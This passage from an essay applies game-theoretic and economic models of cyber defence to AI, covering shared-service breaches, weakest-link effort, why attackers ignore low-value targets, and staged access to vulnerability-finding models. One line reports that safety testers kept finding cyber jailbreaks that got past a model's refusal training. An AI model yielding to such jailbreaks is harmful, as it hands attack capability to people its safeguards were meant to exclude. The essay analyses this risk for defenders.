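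The waste disappears if the asset is worth more than 10, because full protection is then also best for the group. But with 100 firms and an asset worth 6, the group would pay 100 to prevent the same theft. Lou and colleagues find that the waste grows without limit only in the simple model, and that with more general payoffs the total stays within a fixed multiple of the best possible result.

There may also be no equilibrium. Suppose each firm has ten such assets, so full protection costs it 10. If all the firms protect fully, each would rather drop its protection and lose 6, but if they all choose the same lower level, each wants to protect slightly more than the others.

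The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. With two defenders, the attacker can't break a tie between their assets in favour of both. If two firms leave their assets unprotected and each assumes that the attacker will choose the other, both expect to lose nothing, but the attacker will hit one of them. Lou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker breaks ties at random.

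### Breaches that spread

When a breach at one firm can spread to another, firms may instead have too little incentive to protect themselves. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms protect themselves enough against a risk that depends on other firms' choices, with airline security as their first case.

Suppose two AI companies rely on the same software service. A company that doesn't protect itself has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach, which costs it 100. It also exposes the other company to a separate 0.2 chance of a breach through the shared service, which the other company's own protection can't stop. A second breach does no further damage. Protection costs 18. Each cell gives the first company's expected cost, then the second's.

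| | Second company protects | Second company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First company protects | 18, 18 | 38, 20 |
| First company doesn't | 20, 38 | 36, 36 |

If neither protects, each has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of escaping both kinds of breach, so its expected cost is 36. If its partner protects, a company does better to protect too, since protecting costs it 18 and not protecting costs it 20. If its partner doesn't protect, the company does better not to protect either, since its expected cost is then 36 instead of 38. Both companies protecting and neither protecting are therefore both equilibria, although the second costs each company twice as much.

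Protection is worth up to 20 if the other company protects itself but only 16 if it doesn't, because one time in five a breach through the shared service would do the damage even if the company prevented a direct breach. With ten other unprotected companies, each adding its own 0.2 chance of such a breach, protection would be worth only 20 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 2.1.

If protection costs 18, the two companies can escape the bad equilibrium if one protects itself first and lets the other see. But if it costs 25, neither company will protect itself whatever the other does, so each expects to lose 36, although each would lose only 25 if both protected themselves. They would need a contract or a regulation to make sure both do.

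These calculations use a fixed chance of a breach instead of modeling an attacker. Lou and colleagues add an attacker in simulations of networks, including power grids, where an attack on one part can spread to others. When attacks spread weakly, dividing the network among more owners leads to more overspending, as in the ten-firm example. When attacks spread strongly, a moderate number of owners seriously underspend, but many owners can come close to the best level of spending. With many owners, the extra spending to push the attacker elsewhere probably offsets the underspending that comes from ignoring the risk to one another.

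### Whose effort counts

How much one defender's carelessness hurts the others depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to illustrate three cases. A system's reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when a wall's strength depends on all the builders' work. It may depend on the smallest effort (the weakest link), as when a wall is only as good as its lowest point. Or it may depend on the largest effort (the best shot), as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

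Suppose a shared system works with probability 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, given effort *x*. A working system is worth 100 to a large firm and 20 to a small one, and each unit of effort costs either firm 10. Acting alone, the large firm adds effort until the last bit is worth what it costs, so 100*e*⁻ˣ = 10 and the system works 90 per cent of the time. The small firm, acting alone, would stop when 20*e*⁻ˣ = 10, and the system would work 50 per cent of the time.

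| What counts | Who sets the level | Reliability if each firm suits itself (%) | Best reliability for the two together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Large firm | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Best shot | Large firm | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Weakest link | Small firm | 50.0 | 83.3 |

In the first two cases the small firm does nothing and relies on the large one. In the weakest-link case the large firm gains nothing by doing more than the small one, so reliability is at most 50 per cent. It could be lower, because any smaller effort that both firms match is also an equilibrium. Varian expects the firms to settle on the equilibrium with the highest effort, and proves that it is the only one if they move in turn.

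If the firms differ only in their costs of effort, adding more of them tends to make the system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include a firm with very low costs, which raises total effort, but also one with very high costs, which lowers the effort of the weakest link.

The cases also call for different laws. When total effort counts, a court can make the firm with the lowest costs pay for the harm a failure does to everyone else. When security depends on the weakest link, Varian shows that this strict liability is not enough in general, so the court has to set a standard of care and charge only the firms that fall below it.

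### Why attackers leave most weaknesses alone

Most internet users neglect some basic precaution, yet few suffer serious harm in a given year. This would be surprising if each user were only as secure as their weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, explains it by attackers' need to profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

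An attacker who targets everyone therefore faces something closer to a total-effort defence. Suppose a scam costs $1,000 to run, reaches 1,000 people and earns $10 from each unprotected person. It makes a profit only if more than 100 people are unprotected. If 950 people protect themselves, the scam would lose money, so the other 50 are safe too. One person's protection helps the rest in this case, but it puts them at greater risk when the attacker picks a single victim.

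*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that two billion users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one, so most users can't have a persistent attacker of their own. Criminals can reach everyone only with attacks that cost hardly any more when the number of targets doubles, such as mass phishing emails, but most kinds of attack require work on each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who does this work has to find victims worth more than average, which is possible only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people.

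These victims are hard to find. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, according to figures Herley cites. An attacker who can't find such a sign has to leave most of the worthwhile targets alone.

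Breaking in also doesn't produce money by itself. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people called "mules" to pass the money on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley reports that criminals paid about $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers, or less than 20 cents each.

Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) offer evidence from industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. Researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would attack the ones connected to the internet. Dodson and colleagues tracked more than 10,000 such devices over four years and found that the number was growing and they remained unpatched. But in data from 120 decoy systems and 70 million posts on underground forums, they found little sign that criminals had the skill or interest to attack these devices.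 High entry costs and the variety of the devices may have put criminals off.

The argument is about crime for profit. A government that wants a company's model weights doesn't need to sell them, and it has the resources to work on a single target for months. Herley himself thinks the traditional assumption that an attacker will try everything is appropriate where security needs are high.

### Do AI agents make small targets worth attacking?

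*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) forecasts that language models will change these economics. So far, attackers have either put much effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, or used one attack that works on millions of people. Software with a few hundred users is easier to attack than popular software, but attackers have too little to gain from it.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) put the case more strongly in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They expect AI agents to search thousands of neglected systems for weaknesses at almost no additional cost, so attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. They also expect agents to read a victim's files and work out the most profitable way to exploit that victim, which used to take too much human effort.

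Herley's own calculation shows how this could happen. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 100, the attacker in the example needs one success in 2,000 attempts instead of one in 20. The sign that identifies a good target then has to be only 5 times as common among worthwhile targets as among others, a much lower ratio than the mammogram achieves. In the scam example, cutting the cost from $1,000 to $100 makes the attack profitable when more than 10 people are unprotected, so the 50 who had relied on everyone else's caution become victims.

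In the AISI test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. At that price, an attacker who succeeds one time in ten has to make $1,680 from each success to break even, after the cost of turning access into money. Many small businesses have that much to lose. But a hacked home computer sells for 18 cents, so the cost would have to fall more than 900-fold before breaking into one this way paid for itself. The comparison is rough, because the simulated network had no human defenders, a home computer is much simpler to attack, and Herley's prices are old. Still, it suggests that small firms will become worthwhile targets well before ordinary households do.

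Evidence from real incidents is weaker. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. This evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses and doesn't establish that attackers have moved to smaller victims. Showing that would require comparing how often attackers hit small and large organisations before and after capable agents became available. Zhuo and colleagues base their prediction largely on earlier papers and the economic argument.

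Cheaper attacks also leave some limits in place. An agent may find the victim and write the attack, but the thief still needs money mules if the bank can reverse the transfer. Ransom demands avoid that problem, though Herley notes they work best against people without good backups. The prediction is therefore most convincing for victims who can pay the attacker directly, and least convincing for attacks in which getting the money out was always the hard part.

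If it is right, more defenders will need the two-player model. Herley accepts that a defender can't safely ignore any weakness when attacks cost nothing, and AI agents would bring small firms closer to that position.

### Who gets the capability first

A model that finds vulnerabilities can help attackers break in, and defenders can use the same information to fix the flaws. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build such models themselves, use them only in audited test environments, and pass what they learn to agents that can defend but not attack.

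In Varian's model of a defender and an attacker, the chance that the system works depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The side with the lower ratio of cost per unit of effort to value of winning has the advantage. Suppose a unit of effort costs the defender 10 and a working system is worth 100, while a unit of effort costs the attacker 4 and success is worth 20. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter the attacker.

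If AI halves both sides' costs, both ratios halve and the attacker still gives up. If it halves the defender's costs but cuts the attacker's by 80 per cent, the ratios become 0.05 and 0.04. The attacker now keeps trying, and the defender has to make her maximum effort. Who benefits from AI therefore depends on whether it cuts the attacker's costs by more than the defender's.

Timing matters too, and a developer can influence it through staged access, which lets selected defenders use a model's full abilities before anyone else can. Suppose defenders use the model to find a flaw in a widely used program. Its maintainers need 10 days to write a patch, and after that the number of firms still without it halves every 15 days. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, the average firm is exposed for about 32 days. If defenders get a 30-day head start, about 60 per cent of firms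 have installed the patch before attackers get the model, and the average exposure falls to about 9 days.

The head start helps more with finding and fixing flaws than with installing the patches. Finding a flaw is a best-shot problem, since one good search protects every user of the program, so it may be enough to give the model to a few expert teams. Each firm has to install the patch itself, and where a breach can spread, the slowest firm puts the others at risk. Attackers may also work out the flaw from the patch, which shortens the head start. A good measure of whether staged access worked is therefore how many systems had the patches by the time attackers had a comparable model. A list of the flaws that early users found would be poor evidence, since it doesn't show whether firms installed the patches.

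Staged access also depends on keeping the model's full abilities from everyone else. Refusal training is a weak barrier, since AISI kept finding cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Withholding the model altogether is safer, though Zhuo and colleagues warn that models can leak and that other developers can build their own. Defenders lose their head start once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

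Zhuo and colleagues believe that attackers will gain more from AI overall. An attacker can tolerate thousands of failures, while a defender has to deal with every serious weakness, and current tools for detecting vulnerabilities don't predict well which ones attackers will use. They also list results in which the best agents produced working demonstrations of 28.9 per cent of the flaws in one test and patched 22.3 per cent in another. Those two figures are weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because the tests use different software and newer models have appeared since.

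The best argument on the other side is that defenders can search for flaws first. A software company has its own source code and can run an agent on each new version before releasing it, whereas an attacker often has to work from outside. One fix removes the flaw for every customer who installs it, while each break-in has to be worth the attacker's effort. But defenders get these advantages only if someone maintains the software and its users update it.

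AI could favour defenders when the target is a browser that updates itself overnight, and attackers when it is an old factory controller that nobody patches. The industrial devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked belong to the second group. These devices seem to have stayed safe so far because criminals lacked the skill and interest to attack them, but a capable AI agent can supply the skill.
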